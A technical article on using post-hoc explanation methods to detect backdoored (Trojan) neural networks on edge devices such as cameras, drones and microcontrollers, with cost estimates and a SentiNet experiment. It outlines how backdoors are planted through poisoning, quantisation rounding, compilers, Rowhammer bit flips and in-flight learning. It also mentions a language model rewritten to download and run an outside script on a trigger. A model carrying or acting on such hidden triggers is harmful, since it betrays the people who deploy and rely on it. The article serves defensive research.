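# Using post-hoc explanations to detect tampered models on edge devices

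## Tampered models, edge devices and explanation methods

Post-hoc explanation methods estimate why a trained neural network gave a particular output, without retraining it. Most return an attribution map, a set of scores for how much each part of the input, or each unit inside the network, contributed to the output. People first used these maps to understand and debug models, but they may also help with security. If an attacker has planted a hidden behaviour in a network, the explanation of a bad decision might point to whatever triggered it. Many of the networks at risk now run on edge devices, such as cameras, drones, phones and microcontrollers, which run the model where the data is collected. These devices have little memory or power to spare for explanations, and their owners often got the model from someone else.

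A neural network with a backdoor (also called a Trojan) has a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, the network in a roadside camera might classify ordinary stop signs correctly but label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a small yellow sticker on it. Testing the camera on ordinary signs would not reveal the backdoor.

The roadside camera is an invented example, but Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) carried out this attack in *BadNets*, using images from a car-mounted camera. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of training images, relabelled the marked stop signs as speed limits, and trained the network on both the original and altered images. Planting false or manipulated training examples is called poisoning. The trained network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed limits. This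 is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the poisoned images, so a buyer with only clean test images would have had no reason to reject it.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence that a sticker works in the street. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that physical triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. Attackers can reduce some of this sensitivity by varying how the trigger appears during training. *DETOUR* (2026) describes a backdoor in an object detector that responds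 to an ordinary mug, after the attackers trained the detector on views of the mug from several angles and at many sizes and positions.

A sticker can also fool a network that has not been tampered with. In that case the attacker has to search for a pattern, called an adversarial example, that exploits the network's existing mistakes. With a backdoor, the attacker usually picks the pattern first and then alters the network to respond to it.

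### Three moments of tampering

An attacker can change a model before its release, on its way to the device, or on the device itself. A check at one stage cannot detect changes made at a later one.

Before a model is released, anyone who supplies its data, runs its training or publishes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can tamper with it. In a digit-recognition test by Gu and colleagues, poisoned images amounting to 10% of the training set were enough to plant a backdoor. A backdoor can also survive some retraining. When they retrained the last layers of a tampered US road-sign network on clean Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The backdoor's effect was weaker than in the original network but still usable. An attacker who has the weights file may not need to train the model at all. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the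 same level of scrutiny as code'* reported in November 2026 that the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos had rewritten 10 neurons in a language model with eight billion parameters. The model worked normally on a server repair until a "connection refused" error appeared, and then it issued a command to download and run an outside script.

Between release and device, engineers convert the model. The usual step is quantisation, which stores the weights as low-precision numbers, often 8-bit integers:

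$$\widehat{W} = s \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\left\lfloor \frac{W}{s} \right\rceil, n, p\right)$$

Here $s$ is the step size, the brackets round to the nearest integer, and $n$ and $p$ are the smallest and largest integers allowed. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Rounding it up to 0.3 would hardly look suspicious, and a network has millions of such choices. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits these choices. Malicious code in the quantisation tool receives a clean model and picks rounding directions so that the small errors build up from layer to layer when the trigger is present, while accuracy on clean inputs stays close to normal. On VGG-16, a standard image network, the attack success rate reached 100% with a 0.8% loss of accuracy. In a preliminary test, the method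 had more scope at 4 bits than at 8, because rounding the wrong way has less effect when the steps are finer.

Other attackers plant the backdoor before the model is converted, and the conversion activates it. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes language models whose backdoors stay dormant at full precision and activate after compression, although the effect was weak in one of the architectures. Compilers, which translate a network into code for a particular chip, can be exploited in a similar way because they introduce tiny numerical differences. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), models that behaved cleanly before compilation had a 100% attack success rate afterwards, in tests with six models and three compilers. An audit of the published file is therefore weak evidence about the converted copy, and so is an explanation computed from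 that file on a workstation. Every later update that goes through the same tools carries the same risk.

Finally, an attacker can target the device itself. Rowhammer is a technique in which a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that an attacker can insert a Trojan by flipping just one bit. Across tests on four image collections, including one of traffic signs, the attack success rate averaged 99.6% and the loss of accuracy averaged 0.06%.

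Eight of the bits in a 32-bit weight hold an exponent, which sets the size of the number. The attacker looks for a positive weight whose exponent begins with a 0 and has exactly one more 0 among the other seven bits. Turning that second 0 into a 1 always produces a weight between 1 and 2, far larger than most weights in a trained network. The attacker then computes a trigger that makes the input to this weight large. Because the trigger depends on the weight, the attacker cannot choose one in advance, such as a yellow sticker. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, has a few clean samples and can run a program on the same machine.

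Their result concerns full-precision models, but small devices mostly run quantised ones. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-bit attack on quantised models. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) attacked three networks at both 8-bit and full precision, with an average attack success rate of 88.9%. They used a desktop Intel processor whose graphics unit shares memory with the main cores. Usable memory faults differ from one device to the next (*ROBBIN*, 2026), so an attack that works on one camera may not work on another. Rowhammer also needs DRAM, the main memory of phones and larger boards, so it does not apply to the many microcontrollers that keep their weights in flash and other kinds of memory.

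An attacker can also tamper with a running model without accessing its memory or software, because some deployed models keep updating their weights from new data (online learning). In *FIRA*, Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues simulated drones that learn in flight from batches of 32 camera frames. In one scenario, the attacker puts marks on obstacles below the drone's path. The camera records the mark while the distance sensor reports a clear way ahead. The sensor's readings supply the training labels, so the network learns to associate the mark with safety.

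### Three classes of device

What a defender can run depends heavily on the hardware. The figures for the first two hardware classes below draw on *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs* (Millar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *ExecuTorch on Microcontrollers*, a presentation by Meta engineers Ascani and Cremon. The figures for the third are order-of-magnitude estimates. A neural processing unit (NPU) is a chip that efficiently runs forward passes, which compute a model's output from its input.

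| Class | Examples | Working memory | Peak speed, operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | STM32H7A3ZI, ESP32 | about 0.5 to 1.4 MB | typically under 10 billion | milliwatts |
| Board with an NPU | MAX78000, Himax WE2, Milk-V Duo | 0.6 MB, 2.5 MB and 64 MB | 30, 512 and 500 billion | milliwatts; more for the Milk-V, which runs Linux |
| Embedded GPU or phone | Nvidia Jetson boards, current smartphones | gigabytes | around a trillion and up | watts |

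The first two classes overlap because many recent microcontrollers include a small NPU. Ascani and Cremon treat them as one group, typically with less than 10 MiB of memory and less than 5 trillion operations a second. Useful models can run on these devices. A small network that detects whether a person is in view uses 98 KiB of working memory and runs in 21 milliseconds on an Arm Cortex-M55. ResNet-18, an image classifier used in many backdoor experiments, takes about 2.1 MiB of working memory, 11.2 MiB of storage and 129 milliseconds on a simulated signal processor.

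NPUs are fast, but they support only some operations. The accelerator in the MAX78000 handles two-dimensional convolutions only with 1 by 1 or 3 by 3 filters, and Millar and colleagues note that unsupported operations fall back to the much slower main processor. This is a problem for many explanation methods because they need a backward pass, which computes how the output changes with the input or with internal values, and NPUs are designed to run models forwards.

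### How the explanation methods work

Gradient maps are the simplest of the methods. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the score $S_c(I)$ that a network gives to class $c$ for an image $I$, and ask how much it would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a particular image $I_0$ the answer is the derivative

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

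The map shows the largest absolute value of $w$ across the colour channels at each pixel. Computing it takes a single backward pass. On the marked stop sign, a bright patch over the sticker would mean that small changes there affect the "speed limit" score more than small changes elsewhere.

Class activation mapping, or CAM, works with the network's last convolutional layer, where each filter produces a grid of responses $f_k(i,j)$, one for each region of the image. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced it for networks that average each grid into one number and then weight those numbers to get a class score. CAM applies the same weights before the averaging:

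$$\mathrm{CAM}_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(i,j)$$

Class activation mapping needs no backward pass, only the grids and the final weights. *Grad-CAM* (2016) extended the idea to many other convolutional networks by replacing $w_k^c$ with the average gradient of the class score with respect to grid $k$ and discarding negative values. Both methods produce coarse maps. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid of ResNet-18 is 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, and a small sticker may fill only part of it.

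A plain gradient has a blind spot. Suppose a score equals $2x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At $x=1$ the gradient is zero, although the score depends entirely on $x$. A sticker that fully convinces a network could disappear from a gradient map for the same reason. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deal with this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the real input $x$:

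$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \partial_i F(z_t)\, dt, \qquad z_t = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $z_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input, and $\partial_i F$ is the gradient of the score $F$ with respect to pixel $i$. In the example, with a baseline of 0, this gives $x$ an attribution of 1, as it should. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over points along the path approximates the integral, and each point requires a backward pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several sets of axioms that only this method satisfies, with the caveat that each set fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. The factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is zero wherever the input equals the baseline, so with a black baseline a pure black sticker would get no attribution, however much the network relied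 on it.

Perturbation methods leave the inside of the model alone. They change the input, run the model again and watch the output, so black-box access (sending inputs and seeing outputs) is enough. LIME switches patches of the image on and off at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores; the coefficients are the explanation. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score that the masked image received. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which Pan and Mishra (2023), in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, state as

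$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of $M$ features and $f(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. In words, it is the average gain from adding feature $i$, over every order in which the features could arrive. Divide the marked sign into sticker, sign face and background, and suppose that the "speed limit" score is 0.9 when both sticker and face are visible and zero otherwise. The sticker adds 0.9 in the three of six orders where the face came first, so its value is 0.45. The face also gets 0.45 and the background nothing. Even a perfectly computed explanation, then, can give the sticker only half the credit. With 50 regions there are about $10^{15}$ subsets, so practical versions work from a sample.

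Attribution can also go to units inside the network. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, split integrated gradients according to how much passes through a hidden unit $y$, and call the result conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. At each step along the path, the formula multiplies the change in the unit by how strongly the score responds to that unit, then adds up the products. The values in any one layer again add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and summing over the units of a filter gives a score for the filter, which is how Huang and colleagues group units for their drones. In a network with 5,484 filters, Dhamdhere and colleagues had to remove an average of only 3.7 high-conductance filters to change the prediction for an image.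 The correlation with the effect of removing a filter was 0.79 for conductance, but only 0.07 for how strongly the filter responds.

Backdoors may be visible in the last convolutional layer. In a traffic-sign network with a backdoor, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in that layer that were active only when the trigger was in the image. However, they knew the trigger and could compare images with and without it, which a defender normally cannot do.

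### Two questions for a defender

The owner of a roadside camera might want to know whether the current image contains a trigger, such as a sticker. If it does, the sticker contributes to the model's decision, so an attribution map could highlight it. The check must finish before anyone acts on the label, and it must be highly accurate. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs or clean models that a detector flags. At a rate of 1%, a camera that classifies 10,000 clean signs a day would produce about 100 false alarms a day.

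The owner might instead check whether the model has been tampered with. This check can take longer and run on a larger computer, provided the defender has white-box access (the ability to read weights and internal values) to the converted model, or can at least query it. However, the defender usually doesn't have the trigger. The backdoor may play no part when the model correctly classifies a clean stop sign, so explaining that decision may not reveal it. The defender must therefore look for indirect traces in the weights and units, or try to reconstruct the trigger. Verifying which model the device runs would expose a swapped file, but not a backdoor already in the approved file.

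## What explanations cost on small devices

To explain a decision, a device usually has to run its network again, sometimes thousands of times. These extra runs take far longer than the rest of the explanation, so counting them gives a rough estimate of how long each method will take before anyone times it on a particular chip.

### Counting passes

Let $F$ be the time one forward pass takes. A backward pass from the class score to the input involves about the same arithmetic, so we can assume it also takes $F$. Class activation mapping takes about $F$, because the forward pass already produces the grids and the weighted sum takes almost no time. A gradient map takes $2F$. Integrated gradients with $n$ steps takes $2nF$, since each step needs a forward and a backward pass. A perturbation method that tries $N$ altered copies of the image takes $NF$.

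Suppose the roadside camera captures 10 frames a second, so it has 100 ms for each one. Labelling a frame takes one forward pass of 20 ms, about as long as the person detector took on the Cortex-M55, which leaves 80 ms.

| Method | Cost | Time if F = 20 ms | Frames the camera can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | $F$ | 20 ms | all |
| Gradient map | $2F$ | 40 ms | all |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | $2nF$ | 2 s | 1 in 25 |
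| Perturbation, 1,000 copies | $NF$ | 20 s | 1 in 250 |
| Perturbation, 4,000 copies | $NF$ | 80 s | 1 in 1,000 |

The times for class activation mapping and the gradient map include the pass that produces the label. The slower methods can run only in the 80 ms gaps, so 2 seconds of work is spread over 25 frames.

Some of these estimates are optimistic. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland, 2019) also puts the overhead of gradient methods at 100% of a forward pass or more, and notes that an accurate map can take as many as 15 backward passes. Averaging the gradient maps of 15 slightly noisy copies of an image would take the camera 600 ms. Grad-CAM needs less computation because it sends gradients back through only the last few layers.

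Fifty steps is also a low number for integrated gradients. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, give the usual range as 200 to 1,000, which would take the camera 8 to 40 seconds. With too few steps, the sum is a poor approximation of the integral. The completeness property provides a way to check. If $\phi_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $f$ is the network's score for the class, the error is

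$$\delta = \left|\sum_i \phi_i - [f(x) - f(x')]\right|$$

The exact integral would make $\delta$ zero, so engineers can add steps until it falls below a chosen threshold.

Bhat and Raychowdhury reduce the number of steps by spacing them unevenly. In one of their examples, the probability of the predicted class was already 0.83 a quarter of the way from the baseline to the real image and ended at 0.89, so most later steps added little. Their method divides the path into a few intervals, runs the network once at each boundary, and gives each interval a share of the steps proportional to the square root of the change in probability across it. On a Titan Xp graphics card, this reached the same accuracy 2.6 to 3.6 times faster than even spacing. The speedup comes from running fewer passes, so much of it should carry over to smaller chips. With the full speedup, the camera's 2 seconds would become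 0.6 to 0.8 seconds, which is still too long to explain every frame.

Perturbation methods also need fewer copies if a coarse map is enough. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. A map of 7 by 7 regions takes 49 copies, or 980 ms on the camera. Class activation mapping produces a map of the same size in 20 ms. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) compares ways to explain a prostate cancer classifier, in search of faster replacements for occlusion.

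All of these figures are for a chip that runs one pass at a time and has no spare capacity. On a graphics processor (GPU), explanations can add less time. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025) describes a small recurrent network in a mobile phone network, where one prediction took 5 ms on a GPU. By the formula, five gradient steps should have added about 50 ms, but they added 2.8 ms. SHAP with 16 samples should have added 80 ms, but it added an estimated 15 ms. The GPU was only about 63% busy during ordinary predictions, so the explanations could use some of its idle time. A single-core microcontroller has much less spare capacity for this.

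*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detectors for connected devices, points out that the ratio of explanation time to prediction time can also mislead. If a prediction takes tens of microseconds, even a quick explanation has a very large ratio. By the formula, fifty steps of integrated gradients always take as long as 100 forward passes, which is 1 ms for a model that runs in 10 microseconds and more than five minutes for one that runs in 3.2 seconds.

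*Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026) reports a measured time of 3.2 seconds per inference for a small object detector on a Coral Dev Board Micro, which has an 800 MHz Cortex-M7 processor. At that speed, a gradient map would take 6.4 seconds, and a perturbation method would take 53 minutes with 1,000 copies of the image or more than three and a half hours with 4,000. A defender could still use the slower methods to examine a suspicious image overnight, but they are too slow to protect a device that has to act on images as it captures them.

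### Explaining only some frames

A slow method becomes practical if the camera explains only a small fraction of frames, but then it may miss the trigger. Suppose a marked sign is in view for one second, or ten frames. A camera that explains every 25th frame has a 40% chance of explaining one of those ten. The chance falls to 4% at one frame in 250 and to 1% at one in 1,000. A trigger that stays in view, such as a sticker on a sign opposite a fixed camera, gives the defender many more chances to detect it.

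The result also arrives late, because two seconds of computing takes 2.5 seconds when it is spread over the gaps between frames. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 35 metres in that time. Sampling can therefore help someone investigate an attack or take a camera out of service, but it can't stop the first wrong decision.

The device could instead explain only selected frames. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026) describes a Raspberry Pi 4 that predicts temperatures in refrigerated transport and runs SHAP only when it predicts a break in the cold chain. Mean processor use was 1.89% in cycles without SHAP and 2.42% in cycles with it. These averages obscure short peaks in processor use, and memory was measured before SHAP started, so the readings exclude SHAP's memory use. A temperature model also has far fewer inputs than an image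 classifier. Still, the deployment shows that an inexpensive board can run a perturbation method when the model is small and alarms are rare.

This approach is weak for security because the suspect model's own output determines when an explanation runs. In Huang and colleagues' drone scenario, the mark on an obstacle makes the network treat it as safe, so an explanation triggered by an obstacle warning would never run. A better rule would use a trigger the attacker doesn't control through the model, such as random sampling of frames or a mismatch between the label and a map of known road signs.

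### Memory for the backward pass

Too little memory prevents a device from computing an explanation at all, while a slow processor only delays it. During an ordinary forward pass, the software overwrites each layer's output once later layers have used it, so working memory holds only a few layers' outputs at a time. Even so, the detector on the Coral board needed 759 KB, including 698 KB for these outputs. The board has 2 MB of built-in memory.

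A backward pass needs some of the overwritten information. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero, and a gradient passes through it only where the original number was positive, so the device has to store which numbers were positive. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each small group, and the gradient goes back only to that number's position. Standard software such as PyTorch stores the layer outputs in full. *Beyond Occlusion* reports the same problem with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network. It used more memory than the other methods because it had to keep values from the forward pass.

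Bhat, Assoa and Raychowdhury (2022), in *Gradient Backpropagation based Feature Attribution to Enable Explainable-AI on the Edge*, stored only the information needed to compute the gradient, which is one bit for each number entering a ReLU and two bits for each 2 by 2 group in a pooling layer. Convolutions need no stored values because their backward step is another convolution with the same filters, rotated by 180 degrees and with the input and output channels swapped. Training also needs gradients for the weights, which do depend on stored values. For a small network that classifies 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 images, the extra memory fell from 3.4 megabits (about 425 KB) to 24.7 kilobits (about 3 KB).

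Part of that saving comes from the choice of network. The layer list includes only one ReLU, which needs 128 bits, and the two pooling layers need the other 24,576 bits. Many image classifiers have a ReLU after every convolution. Adding masks for four more ReLUs would bring the total here to about 15 KB, still far less than 425 KB. The method also relies on ReLU having only two slopes. The slope of a smooth function such as the sigmoid varies continuously with its input, so one bit isn't enough to store it.

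Bhat and colleagues designed their circuit for three boards with FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The times below come from simulations of the design at 100 MHz, not from measurements on the physical boards.

| FPGA board | Forward pass | Forward and backward pass | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pynq-Z2 | 43.5 ms | 66.8 ms | 53% |
| Ultra96-V2 | 24.6 ms | 40.0 ms | 63% |
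| ZCU104 | 15.3 ms | 26.4 ms | 72% |

The backward pass took less time than the forward pass on all three boards, so a gradient map takes somewhat less time on this hardware than the $2F$ estimate. But the backward pass increased the use of lookup tables, the chip's basic logic cells, from 72% to 99% on the smallest board, the Pynq-Z2.

### Maps that need little or no backward pass

Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) also built an FPGA version of Grad-CAM. They traced most of Grad-CAM's overhead to software that computes derivatives while the network runs, and moved this work to the compiler. For a small version of ResNet-18, Grad-CAM added more than twice the time of a forward pass in ordinary CPU and GPU software, but less than 1% of a forward pass on the FPGA.

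A standard ResNet suits this approach particularly well. It ends with the averaging and single layer of weights that class activation mapping relies on, so the score for class $c$ is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j)$$

where $b_c$ is a constant and $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid, or 49 for a grid of 7 by 7. The derivative of $S_c$ with respect to any cell of grid $k$ is $w_k^c/Z$. It is the same for every image, so a compiler can work it out in advance. Apart from scale and the removal of negative values, Grad-CAM then gives the same map as class activation mapping. VGG-16 has no such shortcut because it has several nonlinear layers after the last grid, and its derivatives change from image to image.

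Mundhenk and colleagues avoid gradients altogether. At each position in a layer, they compare the responses $x_1, \dots, x_r$ of the $r$ filters with their mean $\mu$:

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \mu \log_2\!\left(\frac{\mu}{x_k}\right)$$

The score is high where the filters respond strongly and unevenly. It is 0.127 if half of them respond with 1 and half with 2, but falls to 0.074 if half respond with 2 and half with 3, because the responses then vary less relative to their mean. The method maps this score at five depths of the network and combines the maps. For ResNet-50, Mundhenk and colleagues count 0.3 to 1.0% more operations than a forward pass and a peak of about 117 KB of extra memory.

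The resulting map shows where the network responded strongly, but not which class those responses supported. A sticker and a tree behind the sign might both stand out. Multiplying the map by one from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, adds the class information. Mundhenk and colleagues tested maps by blanking out the pixels that each method rated most or least important, retraining the network and measuring its accuracy. The combined map scored 1.44, slightly above the 1.41 of the best gradient method. Maps that take little computation can therefore be about as good as those that take more at finding the parts of ordinary photographs that a network needs, although this test included no backdoors.

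### Timings on accelerators and boards

Pan and Mishra tried to make the expensive methods faster with Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for matrix arithmetic. Pan and Mishra rewrote three explanation methods as matrix operations. In one of them, a single convolution $K$ stands in for the whole network, so that $X * K = Y$ for an input $X$ and output $Y$. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ turns convolution into multiplication, and the solution is

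$$K = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{F}(Y)}{\mathcal{F}(X)}\right)$$

This avoids many rounds of fitting, but the explanation describes the convolution, which is linear. A linear substitute can't represent a score that depends on a combination of features, such as the marked stop sign's "speed limit" score, which was high only when the sticker and the sign face were both present.

The times in this work were measured on a second-generation cloud TPU with 128 cores and 64 GB of memory. Bhat and colleagues consider server chips of this kind unsuitable for edge devices because of their energy use. Explaining ten input-output pairs on the TPU took between 0.8 and 36.8 seconds, depending on the method and network. Integrated gradients took 0.8 seconds for ResNet-50 and 4.5 seconds for VGG-19, compared with 17.3 and 443 seconds on a desktop Intel processor.

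A later design adapted the approach for edge devices with TPU-style accelerators. It uses approximate instead of exact calculations and is about twice as energy-efficient as earlier exact designs. This helps battery-powered devices, but the saving is small compared with the difference between running one forward pass and running a thousand.

In *Performance Comparison of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Implementation on Two Edge Devices*, Ćojbašić, Despenić and colleagues ran a small YOLO object detector that recognises emergency vehicles, and explained its detections with Grad-CAM. They used boards that a roadside camera could plausibly contain. One was an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, which has a GPU, and the other was a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-8L, an NPU on an add-on board. The Hailo typically detected vehicles faster, but the Jetson was faster once Grad-CAM was included. On the Raspberry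 Pi, the Grad-CAM work had to be split between processors, which slowed the whole process.

The comparison gives speeds only relative to a Raspberry Pi without the accelerator, so it can't show whether either device would meet a 100 ms limit. The Jetson also has more memory and a higher peak speed (40 trillion operations a second, against 13 trillion for the Hailo), so missing gradient support may not explain the whole difference. The result does show that a device's speed at ordinary detection doesn't reliably predict its speed at explanation. Someone who chose the Hailo for its higher frame rate could have less time for a security check than with the Jetson.

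### Microcontrollers

The evidence is thinnest for the smallest devices. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues, 2026) screened explanation methods for a typical Cortex-M7 microcontroller with 512 KB of working memory. Reserving 64 KB for the system, 64 KB for the program's stack and heap, and 200 KB for the model left 184 KB for the explanation method. Class activation mapping and several variants that shrink or simplify its map passed the screening. The paper's catalogue lists Grad-CAM as suitable only for a larger host computer.

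Class activation mapping needed an estimated 27.6 KB of extra memory. This equals the size of the last set of grids in the small MobileNet, which consists of 576 grids of 7 by 7 values at one byte per value. Standard software needed far more, 425 KB, for the backward pass of Bhat and colleagues' much smaller network. The 27.6 KB would fit easily into the 184 KB.

Dehghani and colleagues warn that they measured their timings in their own computing environment, not on the microcontroller. A batch of 16 skin images took 43 to 45 ms there, and the simplified variants added at most about 0.2 ms in the examples they give. These timings support the claim that computing the map adds little time after the forward pass, but they don't show how long the forward pass would take on a Cortex-M7.

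Shrinking maps to save resources can make them much less faithful. In the same experiments, reducing the 7 by 7 map to a single cell made it perfectly stable when the image shifted slightly or gained a little noise. But its fidelity score, which measures how well the map identifies the regions that affect the prediction, fell from 0.94 to 0.05. A single cell can't show where those regions are, so someone looking for a small sticker has particular reason to keep all 49 cells.

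No direct timing of an attribution map on a physical microcontroller has turned up. Dehghani and colleagues cite several systems that generate explanations on small devices, but note that such studies often include little information about computing cost. Engineers have already run backward passes on microcontrollers to train small networks, working out the gradient calculations at compile time and dropping the parts they don't need. An explanation needs less than training does, so computing a gradient map for a small network on a microcontroller looks feasible with suitable software.

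Energy figures for machine learning on small devices are hard to compare across studies. Almeida, Beserra and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* and found little agreement on platforms, measurement procedures or reporting. Sending images elsewhere for explanation also uses energy, and *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) proposes a formula that weighs computing time against communication time.

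### Access to the running model

A defender may be unable to access the values an explanation method needs, even on a device with enough time and memory. The program compiled for an NPU usually uses 8-bit integers and normally contains no backward pass. To get gradients, engineers would have to write the backward pass as additional forward operations and compile those too.

Edge accelerators support some of the necessary operations. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) examines the documentation of ten edge accelerators and finds that all can multiply two sets of activations element by element, the operation that applies a ReLU mask to a gradient. However, the rotated filters might need separate storage, and small gradients could round to zero in 8-bit arithmetic. Bhat and colleagues used 16 bits for their gradients. A single missing operation can also slow the computation.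 The compiler for Google's Edge TPU can split a model only once, so the main processor must run every step from the first unsupported one to the end.

Class activation mapping avoids most of these problems, but the defender has to read the last set of grids, and a compiled classifier may return only the class scores. For a standard ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes, the grids contain 25,088 numbers, about 25 times as many as the scores. Returning the grids as well can slow the device down. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) found that latency on the edge NPUs in the study was determined by the amount of data leaving the NPU rather than the amount of computing.

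The NPU can send less data if it computes the weighted sum in class activation mapping itself. This sum is the same calculation as a convolution with 1 by 1 filters, which even the MAX78000 supports. Only 49 numbers per class then have to leave the NPU. For a camera that distinguishes ten kinds of sign, that makes 490 numbers, fewer than the 1,000 scores of the larger classifier. The defender still needs the original model and the vendor's tools to add the new output and recompile the model.

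Those tools may limit what the defender can do. When Shin tried to supply models with their quantisation already specified, one vendor's compiler rejected them. Another accepted them but ignored their step sizes, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without any error message. Only each vendor's own conversion produced a working model. For the Hailo-8L, Ćojbašić and colleagues report that engineers often have to adapt or even retrain a model before it will compile.

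A defender might therefore prefer to generate explanations from a copy of the model on another computer, but the copy may behave differently. In Shin's tests, 8-bit versions of a model gave the same prediction for only 958 to 965 of 1,000 inputs when two devices used different integer routines. The explanations may also differ. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) investigates this by comparing Grad-CAM and LIME maps before and after quantisation.

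Perturbation methods can query the model on the NPU directly, so they explain the model that is actually running. They can also be faster than gradient methods, even though they need more passes. Suppose that a forward pass takes 2 ms on the NPU and 200 ms on the main processor. A gradient map on the main processor takes about 400 ms, while a 7 by 7 occlusion map, which needs 49 altered copies of the input, takes 98 ms on the NPU.

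Another option is to build the explanation into the network. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with 8-bit operations that produces its own explanation map during the forward pass. In a comparison with post-hoc methods, the map was among the fastest to produce, but it wasn't the most faithful to the model's behaviour. A buyer can't add this design to a finished camera. If the supplier is the suspected attacker, the buyer would also have to trust that the supplier hadn't tampered with the part that draws the map.

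If a supplier encrypts the weights or delivers only a compiled file, the owner has only black-box access, and the main option is a perturbation method. LIME, RISE and SHAP all work best with the class score, but some devices return only the top label. On such a device, covering the whole sticker on the stop sign would still change the label back to "stop". Covering a corner of the sticker might lower the "speed limit" score from 0.9 to 0.6, but the label would stay the same.

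## Experiments that explain single inputs to catch a trigger

When a sticker on a stop sign triggers a tampered model to predict "speed limit", the attribution map for that prediction should be brightest over the sticker. Every map has a brightest region, though, and on an ordinary stop sign it might be the letters, so a defence that looks for this region also needs a step that separates triggers from ordinary content.

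### Pasting the region onto other images

Most triggers work on any image, while ordinary content doesn't. The letters of a stop sign, pasted onto a photograph of another sign, would rarely make the network answer "stop". A trigger would take over the label almost every time. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, turned this difference into a test with four steps:

1. The network labels the image. It also labels many segments of the image separately, which suggests up to two other classes that might be present.
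2. Grad-CAM produces a map for the predicted label, and SentiNet keeps the parts above 15% of the map's maximum. It also makes versions of this region without the parts that matter for the other classes, since those parts are probably ordinary content.
3. SentiNet pastes each region onto 100 clean images and counts how many of them receive the suspicious label.
4. It fills the same regions with random noise, pastes those instead, and records the network's average confidence.

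The fourth step separates triggers from large regions that change labels just by covering the object. Noise of the same size would also cover the object and lower the network's confidence. A trigger changes the labels of many images, but noise in its place barely lowers confidence. Chou and colleagues measured both effects on clean images, fitted a curve along the edge of the results, and flagged any image that fell too far beyond it. The defender needs some clean images but no examples of triggers.

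| Network | Trigger or patch | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, with a backdoor | Square in the corner | 365 of 368 (99.2%) | 1 of 400 (0.25%) |
| Road signs, with a backdoor | Yellow flower | 114 of 134 (85.0%) | 19 of 145 (13.1%) |
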